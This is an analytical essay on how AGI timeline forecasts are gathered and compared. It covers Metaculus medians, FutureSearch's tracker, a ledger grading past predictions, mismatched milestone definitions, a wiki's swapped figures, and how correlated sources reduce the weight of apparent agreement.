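| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | 6½ years |

The move to later dates is the most surprising part of the table. *Timeline* places it in late 2025, when the median went from July 2031 to November 2033. The median would have moved later even if forecasters had not become more doubtful about AI, because a year had passed without AGI. Some of them probably had become more doubtful as well.

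In February 2025 the median was mid-2030, and the middle half of the forecast ran from December 2026 to March 2039. If 10% of the probability was on the next twelve months and they pass without AGI, 90% remains, and half of that is 45%. The new median is therefore the date when the original forecast's cumulative probability reaches 10% + 45% = 55%. If that probability rises in a straight line between mid-2030 and March 2039, it reaches 55% in spring 2032.

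By this estimate, about half of the move to November 2033 came from the passage of time alone. The March 2026 median, August 2032, is only a few months later than the February 2025 forecasts implied. The estimate is rough, and the real curve was probably steeper just after its median, which would make the share due to the passage of time smaller. Even so, someone who saw only the dates would think forecasters had changed their minds more than they had.

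The group of forecasters has also changed. Epoch AI's 2039 figure came from 314 people, and by October 2025 about 1,800 had forecast on the question. Some of the movement in the forecast since 2022 must reflect who joined.

The median for weakly general AI has changed much less. *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (Astral Codex Ten, 2021) put it at 2036 in February 2021, and in December 2025 it was October 2027. The median for general AI was more than 30 years later than this at the start of the decade, but less than six years later by the end of 2025. Metaculus forecasters now expect a few years of further work after AI passes the easier tests, rather than decades. This is arguably a bigger change in opinion than the shift in either date, and a headline that merges the two questions can't show it.

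### FutureSearch's tracker of named forecasters

FutureSearch's chart, last updated in April 2026, tracks only forecasters who have published at least two precise forecasts with confidence intervals, using similar definitions of AGI. Its 15 entries include the Metaculus community, FutureSearch itself, company heads such as Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and independent forecasters such as Peter Wildeford.

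*Timeline*, which has looser standards, shows why these requirements matter. It includes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. In March 2024 Huang expected AGI within five years, meaning an AI that beats most people by 8% on a set of tests. In late 2025 he said that, for practical purposes, AGI had already arrived. On a chart, this would look like a dramatic change of forecast, but it mostly reflects a change in what he meant by AGI.

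FutureSearch rounds the date of every forecast to about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 or April 2026. A forecast made in January 2026 can therefore appear under late 2025, for which the author apologises. Rounding makes the chart easier to read but can hide changes in the forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives a fuller record for one forecaster in the chart, Daniel Kokotajlo, with a source for each date. His median was 2029 in early 2022, 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, and 2028 in February 2025, so his forecast for "early 2025" could be either 2027 or 2028, depending on the month.

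The chart shows three phases. Between 2023 and early 2025, most forecasters moved to earlier dates, though a few, such as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, did not. During 2025, several moved to later dates, including Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, Amodei, Wildeford and the Metaculus community, and only Benjamin Todd moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster who changed their forecast moved earlier, including the chart's author.

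The finding for 2026 is limited because it covers only people who published a new forecast, and people impressed by the latest AI systems may be more likely to publish one than people who saw nothing surprising. The Metaculus series is a useful check because it doesn't depend on anyone writing a post, and it also moved earlier, by more than a year between February and March 2026. The finding for 2025 has a different weakness, because part of each move to a later date may again be due only to the passage of time.

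The author attributes each phase to the companies that were prominent at the time. Forecasts moved earlier in "the ChatGPT era", later when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini had the attention, and earlier again in "the Anthropic era". This can't be tested, because there are only three phases and each has a different explanation. The author seems to know this, and tells readers to "take from that what you will".

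FutureSearch also has a commercial interest in the subject, because a company that sells AI forecasting benefits if readers think AI is improving quickly. It is one of the forecasters in its own chart, and the post ends with an advertisement for its AI research and forecasting service. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, names it among the startups that build specialised AI forecasters. FutureSearch also chose the sample. The post's author decided whose definition was close enough to include, and believes the people in the chart have the best track records, but doesn't score them. This doesn't mean the chart is wrong, and anyone can look up the forecasts, which are public.

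Trackers also go out of date unless someone updates them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026, but the last point on the chart is from seven months before that.

### Dates without reasons

Live figures show reversals that a review can miss. Todd's March 2025 review described groups whose forecast dates for AGI had been getting earlier for years, but within eight months the Metaculus median had moved later by about two years. However, charts rarely include the reason for a change.

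In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier and published their reasons. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed mainly to faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. A reader who thinks coding tasks are a poor guide to everything else can give the revision less weight. FutureSearch's chart shows the same revision only as a small change in an icon's position, without the reasons behind it.

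The reasons two forecasters disagree can also affect how they respond to new evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks (standard tests of AI), such as the mathematics test FrontierMath. But Epoch AI points out that the disagreement between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades, is largely about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards HLMI. A year of excellent benchmark results should therefore move Lifland's date a good deal and might barely move Erdil's. Both are in FutureSearch's chart, but readers can't predict this difference from their medians and intervals alone.

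Metaculus collects reasons as well as forecasts. In March 2026 its page for general AI had 650 comments and a list of "key factors" that users vote on. A Chinese war with Taiwan had the most votes, with 84, and strong US regulation of AI companies had 52. Each factor is labelled with its effect on the date, but the labels appear to be reversed. Longterm Wiki's copy of the page marks a war over Taiwan, strict regulation and a loss of funding as "earlier", and reliable AI agents as "later". This may be a fault in how the site displays the votes. A dashboard that copied the labels would show readers the opposite of what most forecasters presumably meant.

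Written reviews explain their reasoning better than dashboards do. A reader of Todd's 80,000 Hours review can see why he distrusts each group of forecasters and can disagree with him. But when the facts change, someone has to rewrite the argument, which takes far longer than updating a number.

### Grading the forecasts that have come due

Dashboards and trackers show what people expect, but not whose predictions have been right. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) instead records well-known predictions about AI, sets a rule for grading each one, and gives a verdict when the deadline passes. Every entry links to archived evidence and has a dated history of changes. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the verdicts blind.

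On 4 September 2026 the ledger had 11 predictions, of which five had been settled, with one hit and four misses. The hit was a bet by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. That year, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. The misses were:

- Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years
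- Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's forecast of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The ledger's verdicts depend on the rules it uses to grade forecasts. Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that the technology would "do better than radiologists" and that people should stop training them. The ledger grades this by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It had not, and the number of radiologists in the US grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Hospitals clearly still needed radiologists, which is strong evidence against Hinton's advice. But it doesn't show whether AI could read scans better than radiologists could, which was his main claim.

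A 20% success rate is also weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because it comes from only five cases and the ledger deliberately selects the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be bolder than most. Todd scored whole groups and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that most had expected AI to improve too slowly. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18. The ledger would count many of those predictions as misses. Todd's approach treats a prediction that comes true a year late very differently from one that never comes true, which seems more useful to someone trying to plan.

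None of the five settled predictions gives a date for AGI, although Musk's comes close. The ledger includes Hassabis's forecast of AGI in five to ten years and Yann LeCun's that human-level AI is a decade away, but both were still pending in September. Until a forecast is settled, the ledger offers only a judgment of whether it is on track, and these judgments are less stable than the verdicts. The AI Forecast Ledger issue of 15 August listed 12 predictions, one of them on track. Three weeks later the ledger listed 11, three of them on track, although no further prediction had been settled. AI Forecast Ledger's daily news feed, *The Wire* (2026), was still running in late November, but its items are kept separate from the evidence for the verdicts.

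Most of the forecasts on a dashboard also shouldn't be graded as hits or misses, because a median date has an even chance of passing without AGI. Judging the accuracy of their probabilities would require scoring many such forecasts together, and there is only one arrival of AGI to score them against.

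## Do the sources set side by side forecast the same event?

No. Compilers put all the dates under one label, but the forecasters were answering different questions. The main milestones, with their conditions shortened:

| Milestone | What counts as arrival | Physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
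| Full automation of labor | For every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a fairly easy Turing test, scores 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns, reaches the top quarter of students in SAT mathematics, and learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | No |
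| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car from instructions, averages 90% on MMLU with at least 75% in each subject, and solves 90% of a set of APPS problems at the first attempt | Yes |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), "advanced AI" | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answers questions well in many fields, does well on interview-level APPS problems, and learns Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours of play or less | No |
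| Samotsvety, AGI | A system passes an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who can consult experts | No |
| Transformative AI (TAI), Cotra's report | Software changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Not specified |
| FutureSearch tracker | Machines can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, AGI | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | No |

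(MMLU is a set of exam questions on academic subjects, and APPS is a set of programming problems.)

The definitions differ on cost as well as ability. HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, while the panel's AGI can cost five times as much. Samotsvety's Turing test has no cost condition, so a single, very expensive system could count as AGI.

The forecasts also differ on who decides whether AGI has arrived. According to Longterm Wiki's copy of the general AI question, Metaculus administrators judge whether a Turing test was well designed, and one successful demonstration is enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates depend on a majority of its panel agreeing that AGI exists, so they include the time it takes to convince the panel. A footnote to the institute's summary describes the milestone differently, as AI that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical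 work tasks". That standard is higher than the 90th percentile and has no cost limit.

Some forecasts exclude disruptions that others include, so a compiler who puts them in the same column is comparing forecasts made under different conditions. The HLMI question was conditional on science continuing undisturbed, while Samotsvety's forecasters allowed for a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan and thought AGI by 2030 was roughly 20% more likely without one. If they meant 20% in relative terms, not 20 percentage points, their average of 31% would rise to about 37% without a blockade or invasion.

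Forecasters also disagree about which of these events is harder to reach, so someone converting a TAI date into an AGI date doesn't know whether to add or subtract years. Cotra considered HLMI harder to reach than TAI, because machines that only complement human workers could still transform the economy. The XPT's superforecasters thought TAI was much harder than AGI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that they gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 but only 3.8% for TAI, which the organisers defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year.

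### All tasks by 2047, all occupations by 2116

The best evidence that wording matters comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labor. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to random subsets of its 2,778 respondents. The HLMI results come from 1,714 people and the full automation results from 774. Because assignment was random, differences between the people in the two groups are very unlikely to explain the 69-year gap.

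The same thing happened in earlier rounds. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 50% dates of 2061 for tasks and 2136 for occupations from the 2016 round, and 2060 and 2164 from the 2022 round. The date for occupations also changes much more between rounds. It moved 28 years later between the first two rounds and 48 years earlier in the next, while the date for tasks moved by one year and then 13.

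The gap between the HLMI and full automation forecasts is much smaller at low probabilities. Respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a gap of ten years. In Adamczewski's rerun of the survey's original method, the 20% dates are 20 years apart. The choice of event therefore makes less difference when a compiler quotes early dates, as Todd did, than when a compiler quotes medians.

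The survey team doesn't know what causes the gap. One possibility, as noted earlier, is that only the HLMI question assumed undisturbed science. It would take a lot of expected disruption to produce a difference this large. In Adamczewski's rerun, full automation has a 20% chance by 2051, when HLMI is slightly above 50%. Suppose respondents saw the two as the same event, and let d be the chance of a major disruption. Then

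20% ≥ (1 − d) × 50%

so d must be at least 60%. It's hard to believe that the respondents as a group were that gloomy about science.

The order of the questions may better explain the gap. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for that too. Full automation can't come before the last occupation is automated, so anyone who had just given a late date for one job had a reason to give a late date for full automation. People who got the HLMI question had no such prompt. If this is the explanation, the later date may be the more carefully considered of the two, which is a problem for compilers who quote only 2047.

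The January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests two more explanations, which the team dropped from the corresponding passage of the 2025 journal version. Respondents may have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. Or they may have given dates for when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility.

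The preprint also has some evidence against the first explanation. When respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last, the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and sport (39). Apart from healthcare, these answers don't suggest that respondents were worried about robots' manual dexterity. They may partly reflect computer scientists' belief that their own work is especially hard. The adoption explanation is harder to check, but it fits Todd's guess that respondents pictured people keeping some jobs that AI could do better.

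The survey also produced a third estimate. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and the team extended that pace into the future. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. This is weak support for the earlier date, because HLMI requires every area to reach human-level performance and each projection covers only one.

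The HLMI date shifted by 17 years depending on whether the question asked for years or probabilities. Whether a question asked about "tasks" or "occupations" made about four times as much difference.

### Four answers from the superforecasters

The XPT provides similar evidence from a smaller group. These are the superforecasters' median probabilities for four milestones by 2070:

| Milestone | Chance by 2070 |
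|---|---|
| "Advanced AI", the four-part test in the table above | over 50% (median date 2060) |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | about 42%, interpolated between 2050 and 2100 |
| AGI: cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has a comparably profound effect | 13% |
| TAI: world output grows by more than 15% in a year | 3.8% |

Some of the spread is reasonable, since a system could pass a Turing test and play Atari games without replacing anyone's labour. But it's odd that the superforecasters considered Bostrom's agreement that AGI exists three times as likely as AGI itself, unless they expected him to use a much looser definition.

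The method changed as well as the wording. The AGI and TAI figures come from a survey after the tournament, with 78 superforecasters instead of about 30, no teamwork and no reward for accuracy. Some of the survey answers are inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3% chance that growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2100, which is lower than the chance they gave for before 2070. About 26% of them put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Even if a compiler matched every definition, some differences would remain because of how the questions were asked.

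### Too strict and too lenient at once

Todd, of 80,000 Hours, thinks Metaculus's general AI question is both too strict and too lenient. He considers it too strict because it requires general robotic abilities, which lag behind the rest of AI, so an AI could do remote jobs or help with scientific research before it could assemble the model car in the question. He also thinks it's too lenient because none of its four conditions requires an AI to pursue a goal over a long period or to have new scientific insights, so an AI could meet them all and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

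Both criticisms can be right because the question resolves only when a single system meets the last of the four conditions. That date would match the one most readers care about, when AI becomes able to do most remote jobs, only by luck. Suppose AI passes the Turing test and both benchmarks in 2028 and can do most remote jobs in 2030. If it can't build the car until 2033, the question resolves three years too late for those readers. If it can build the car in 2028, the question resolves two years too early.

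A breakthrough in robotics could therefore move the Metaculus median years earlier while providing very little evidence about when AI will be able to run a research project.

The blog Forecasting AI Futures reached much the same view in early 2025. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had already scored 88.7% on MMLU, just short of the required average, so the blog expected robotics or APPS to be the last condition met. If too many APPS problems contain errors, even a capable system could be unable to reach 90%. The blog called the question only a rough proxy for AGI and preferred a Manifold definition, an AI that can perform "any intellectual task that a human being can". That is closer to what people usually mean by AGI, but it leaves far more to the judgment of whoever settles the market. The blog also describes an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defines AGI as a system able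 to generate at least $100 billion in profits. That definition is easier to verify, but it measures business success as much as intelligence.

Passing Samotsvety's Turing test is an unreliable sign of an AI's economic impact. A reader of Samotsvety's update pointed out that judges might still find ways to unmask an AI long after it had transformed the economy, a problem Samotsvety had acknowledged. An AI that passed might also have no economic effect because of regulation or cost. Samotsvety's eight forecasters treated the definition only as a guide, so each may have forecast a slightly different event.

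### What compilers do about it

Epoch AI only warned that its sources "forecast slightly different things", which understates the difference. In the 2022 survey it used, the dates for tasks and for occupations were more than a century apart. The warning also doesn't help a reader correct the average, because it doesn't give the size or direction of the error.

80,000 Hours lists a definition for each group in its summary table, which is more useful because readers can judge the fit themselves, but several of the definitions are wrong. For example, the table gives the Metaculus definition for Samotsvety, while Epoch AI's review correctly records that Samotsvety used an adversarial Turing test. The error probably arose because Samotsvety based its definition on a Metaculus question. That question was presumably about Turing tests, since Samotsvety's definition doesn't include robotics or benchmark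 scores.

The XPT row has the same mistake. The tournament's "advanced AI" question shares some conditions with Metaculus's general AI question, but it requires an Atari game instead of robotics. The review's text repeats the mistake, and 80,000 Hours had not corrected it as of September 2026. The review also makes a smaller mistake about HLMI, which it describes as AI doing every task "better or more cheaply" than humans. The survey required both, so AI that was cheaper but worse than humans would meet the review's definition but not the survey's.

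Correcting the XPT row makes the disagreement between forecasters larger. When the tournament closed in October 2022, its superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, while Metaculus's median for general AI, which has stricter conditions, was 2040. The superforecasters expected the easier milestone 20 years later, so the gap would probably have been wider if both groups had answered the same question.

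The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel is a similar case. Its definition of AGI excludes physical work and allows the system to cost more than a human, so AGI should arrive before HLMI. Yet the panel's median expert gave a slightly later date for AGI than the 2023 survey gave for HLMI. In these two cases, the different definitions make the disagreement look smaller than it is.

FutureSearch instead leaves out forecasters whose definitions are too far from its own, though some of the definitions it includes match only loosely. The post's title refers to "all cognitive labor", but its definition covers only "most" of it, and the last few per cent could take years. The chart also includes the Metaculus community forecast, presumably from the general AI question, which requires a robot and doesn't mention labour.

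Loosely matched definitions do little harm in FutureSearch's chart, because it mainly shows whether each forecaster has moved earlier or later. If Metaculus's definition is an equally poor match in 2023 and 2026, the direction of the change is still meaningful. The mismatch matters when someone uses the chart to conclude that one forecaster expects AGI sooner than another.

The simplest solution is to report each milestone separately. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* gives both survey dates and both Metaculus medians as of July 2025 (2033 for general AI and 2027 for weakly general AI). It also gives the survey's combined date of 2073, with a note that this date depends on the two wordings meaning the same thing.

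### A weak AI date under a general AI label

Compilers who copy figures without their definitions can make much larger errors. Longterm Wiki's *AGI Timeline*, last edited on 29 January 2026, reports that Metaculus forecasters have a median of November 2027 for the first general AI. The real median was more than five years later. Here are the wiki's figures beside those on the Metaculus page for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which shows both questions:

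| Question | Longterm Wiki, January 2026 | Metaculus, 30 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | November 2027, over 1,700 forecasters | June 2033, about 1,800 forecasters |
| Weakly general AI | November 2033, over 1,800 forecasters | October 2027, about 1,700 forecasters |

The wiki's editors almost certainly swapped the two questions. The dates and the numbers of forecasters match if the rows are swapped. The wiki's range for weakly general AI, December 2028 to September 2045, is nearly identical to the one Metaculus showed for general AI in October. November 2033 is the median that 80,000 Hours reported for general AI in February 2026.

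Longterm Wiki had the correct figure in its own archive. Its *Metaculus Question* stores a copy of the general AI page from 26 February 2026, which gives a median of April 2033. Another stored copy gives a median of September 2032 for mid-March.

The same row has a second error. The wiki calls July 2026 to February 2031 an 80% interval, but an older copy of Metaculus's weak AI page labels the ends of such ranges as the 25% and 75% points, so this one is a 50% interval. A reader of the wiki would think there was about a 10% chance of a date after February 2031. The forecasters had given 25%, and they were forecasting a much easier milestone.

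The swap also made forecasts appear to be moving earlier when they were moving later. In a table of how forecasts have changed, the wiki lists a Metaculus median of 2030 for 2025 and November 2027 for 2026, and records the change as three years earlier. The general AI median had actually moved about three years later, from mid-2030 to 2033.

Other figures on the page come from different periods or appear without their original definitions. The wiki puts the Metaculus forecast at 2040 to 2045 in one place and mid-2030 in another. The mid-2030 figure appears alongside a roughly even chance on Manifold of AGI before 2028, and both match what Forecasting AI Futures reported in early 2025. The wiki also presents the AGI Timelines Dashboard's headline date as a forecast of "Transformative AI", although none of the dashboard's five questions is about that. It quotes 80,000 Hours on the Metaculus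 forecast falling to five years away, a figure that was out of date by January 2026.

The error appears in the most visible parts of the page, including its description and a summary written by a language model, and in a second online copy of the page. It doesn't appear in the wiki's summary of its page on AGI development, which still gives the older Metaculus median of 2031. The mistake matters because the forecasts for the two Metaculus questions were still a little over three years apart in late October 2026.

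The wiki's table lists general AI as arriving six years before weakly general AI, so readers could tell that something was wrong without visiting Metaculus.

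## Are the sources independent, representative and equally recent?

Agreement among sources is weak evidence if they got their dates from each other, even if they all forecast the same event. A commenter on the 2022 forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recalled an extreme case from 2018, in which more than a dozen people said that AI would soon pass a certain threshold and believed it because smart people they trusted said so. Further questioning traced the claim back to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind.

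A compiler could have listed a dozen forecasts there, all based on what Hassabis knew. About a year later he turned out to be right, so the others probably did well to defer to him, but counting their forecasts would have added no evidence beyond his own statement.

The post's author suspects that AGI forecasts generally work like this, and that everything people know about timelines may come from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Anyone who treats each repetition as new evidence will become too confident. The post gives no data to support the suspicion, but many links between sources in well-known compilations are easy to trace.

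### Who draws on whom

Epoch AI's 2023 table lists both Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model and her personal forecast. Epoch AI points out that she derived the forecast from the model, so how much the forecast should change a reader's view depends largely on how much they already trusted the model. Holden Karnofsky's forecast also draws on several of the models in the table. Cotra and Tom Davidson both wrote their reports for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-led, so four of the ten rows come from one organisation. Open Philanthropy's two models receive 0.78 of the weight given to models.

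The two judgment-based forecasts that Epoch AI's staff trusted most, from Samotsvety and Metaculus, are also connected. Samotsvety picked its members partly for their Metaculus results, so the two groups share a style of forecasting and perhaps some forecasters.

The superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gave much later dates, but they weren't fully independent of the other sources. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that teams cited Cotra's model, Karnofsky's forecasts and the recent shift of other forecasts toward earlier dates among the arguments for early AGI. The superforecasters also influenced each other. Over the four months of the tournament, the spread of their dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35% (only nine of them answered). Because the thirty or so superforecasters spent months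 trying to persuade each other, their dates aren't thirty independent estimates.

Three of the five series on the AGI Timelines Dashboard come from Metaculus. The questions behind all five depend on some form of Turing test. If nobody runs a rigorous one, all five dates could move later together, however capable AI has become.

FutureSearch's tracker has the most links between named people. AI Futures Project published a history of Daniel Kokotajlo's and Eli Lifland's medians, with the reasons for many of the changes. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. That August he gave a median of the end of 2029 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, whose view he broadly shared. Lifland thinks Cotra's 2022 update may have helped move him to 2038 by January 2024. He attributes his next move, to 2035, at least partly to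 "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". The tracker's chart has separate entries for all five people and for Metaculus, where both Kokotajlo and Lifland have entered forecasts.

The same names also recur across compilations. 80,000 Hours mentions Lifland as a leader of Samotsvety, then cites the AI 2027 project, in which he took part, as a more recent forecast. FutureSearch's chart includes both Lifland and Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours review. *Broad timelines* (2026), an essay by the existential risk philosopher Toby Ord, includes Todd's illustrative arrival curve and notes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had reproduced it as a fair picture of his own uncertainty. A compiler could therefore count the same curve twice, once under Todd's name and once under Patel's.

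Ord's own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. He argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a wide distribution, so his forecast is partly a summary of theirs. Counting it alongside theirs as an independent opinion would be a mistake.

Some forecasters try to keep their stated forecasts independent. One commenter on Ord's essay usually states probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone, "to avoid deference cascades". The commenter admits that this independent view is hard to separate from one that defers to others, because their own views come from talking to so many people.

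Shared inputs can also make a single forecaster's methods seem to confirm each other. In AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimates when AI will be able to replace human programmers at a leading AI company. His three methods extrapolate the length of coding tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI company revenue. He was struck that all three gave basically the same answer "independently", and became slightly more confident.

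"Slightly more confident" seems about right, because the three methods feed into the same model and Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them. The methods also share data series that one of his co-authors calls rough and that nobody had updated since December. For the speed-up method, he chose a doubling time of five months, longer than the company data suggested, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. According to a note in the update, the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at results while choosing inputs.

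### How many independent sources are five sources worth?

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. Take n forecasts whose errors are all about the same size, and let r be the average correlation between those errors. If r is 0, one forecaster's mistake tells you nothing about another's. If r is 1, they all make the same mistake. The effective number of independent sources is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

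The formula comes from asking how much averaging helps. If each error has variance s², the average of the n forecasts has an error variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is how many fully independent forecasts you would need to average to do equally well. For five sources with r = 0.6,

5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.5

If the errors in five sources' forecasts have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the five are worth about as much as one and a half independent sources. For example, if each source's date typically misses by 15 years, averaging five independent sources would cut the typical error to under 7 years, but averaging these five would cut it only to about 12.

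Adding more sources of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r:

| Correlation r | 5 sources | 15 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 15 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Nobody knows r for AGI forecasts, and the 0.6 is only an example. Measuring r would require many forecasts by the same sources on events that have already happened, but AGI will arrive only once. The spread of the forecasts around their average isn't enough to estimate r, because it depends on s²(1 − r). A tight cluster could mean that the forecasters are accurate (small s) or that they share their mistakes (large r). The medians from Metaculus, Samotsvety and Cotra in Epoch AI's table are within four years of each other, and either explanation would fit.

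Some evidence suggests that the sources' errors are correlated, with r well above zero. AI progress after 2022 surprised researchers, Metaculus forecasters and superforecasters in the same direction, which wouldn't happen so consistently if their errors were unrelated. They had all seen the same AI systems, so they could share a mistake without reading each other's forecasts.

Double counting has less effect on the average itself. Removing Cotra and Karnofsky from Epoch AI's judgment-based group, while keeping the relative weights of the other three, raises the combined probability of AGI by 2050 from 57% to 59%. Sorting the five into clusters (Cotra with Karnofsky, Metaculus with Samotsvety, and the researcher survey alone) and weighting each cluster equally gives 51%, mainly because the survey's weight rises from 0.08 to 0.33. All three results make AGI by 2050 slightly more likely than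 not, but they don't come from five separate inquiries.

### Who gets in, and which way does that push the result?

Epoch AI named two works that did not meet its inclusion rules. Kokotajlo's forecast was less fully explained, and David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a statistical model of world economic growth, contained no explicit AGI forecast.

Leaving out Kokotajlo pushed the combined forecast later, though probably not by much. His median was 2027 in December 2022, a month before the review came out. If he had given AGI a 65% chance by 2030 (a guess, but consistent with his median) and received a tenth of the weight, the judgment-based probability for 2030 would have risen from 25% to about 28%. Including him would have changed the table's range much more, moving the earliest median from 2039 to 2027.

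Roodman's model would have complicated one of the review's main findings, that outside-view models give later dates than inside-view ones. It extends the long acceleration in world output and, taken literally, implies that output goes to infinity around the middle of this century. The model doesn't forecast AGI, so Epoch AI would have had to invent a link between output and AGI. But a reader who sees only Davidson's model and the two other outside-view models in the table could conclude that forecasts based on history always give late dates.

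AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons why predictions that human-level AI will arrive early are more likely to become public than predictions of a later arrival. For example, people tend to mention beliefs they think others don't share. Someone who expects human-level AI only after 2050 may also never bring it up. AI Impacts found no compelling reason for a bias towards late dates, except that extremely distant ones may be surprising enough to publicise.

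People who expect a field to succeed are more likely to join it. In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, AI Impacts expects this to make AI researchers' predictions too early, and to affect AGI researchers' predictions even more. The bias should matter less for forecasts made with an explicit procedure that others can check, but most AGI forecasts depend heavily on personal judgment. In 2021, when his median was 2060, Lifland tried to correct for a similar bias by assuming that people in AI and AI safety lean towards early dates.

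AI Impacts (2015) expected most publication biases to be much weaker in surveys than in voluntary statements. This is a good argument for the researcher survey, but Epoch AI's staff gave it the least weight of their five judgment-based sources.

80,000 Hours made a less obvious choice. The XPT had 89 experts as well as 80 superforecasters, but only the superforecasters appear in its table. The experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Leaving the experts out makes the tournament look more sceptical about early AGI than it was. There is a reasonable case for doing so, because many of the experts studied nuclear war or biological risks, and the nine AI specialists who answered are too few to represent their field. (Their median was also 2046.)

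FutureSearch includes only people who have made at least two dated forecasts, which suits a chart about changes of mind. But this rule leaves out sceptics who refuse to give a date, and anyone who gave a distant date once and never saw a reason to revise it. The people who remain think about AGI timelines regularly, and such people tend to expect AGI sooner. The rule therefore probably makes the chart's dates too early to represent expert opinion in general, though FutureSearch doesn't claim that they do.

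Rules like these are still better than none, because a compiler who applies a stated rule has less room to pick forecasts that support a favourite conclusion. Requiring an explanation also helps readers spot shared inputs. They can tell that Cotra's two forecasts are related only because she explained both. A median alone also isn't enough to draw a curve. Epoch AI's curve for Karnofsky was already doubtful with two usable points, and a curve for Kokotajlo would have been mostly Epoch AI's own invention.

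### Old forecasts beside new ones

In the 80,000 Hours table, the forecasts of superforecasters from 2022 appear beside those of company leaders from 2025. Here are its five rows in order of age:

| Group | Date of forecast | Year with a 25% chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | October 2022 | 2047 |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | about 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 |
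| Metaculus forecasters | January 2025 | 2027 |
| AI company leaders | January 2025 | 2026 |

Newer forecasts give earlier dates, with one exception. The differences in the right-hand column could therefore reflect disagreement among the five groups or a general shift toward earlier dates between 2022 and 2025. Metaculus's median for general AI moved nine years earlier in about two years, from 2040 at the end of October 2022 to 2031 in December 2024. A compiler who listed those two medians as separate groups would mistake a change over time for a disagreement.

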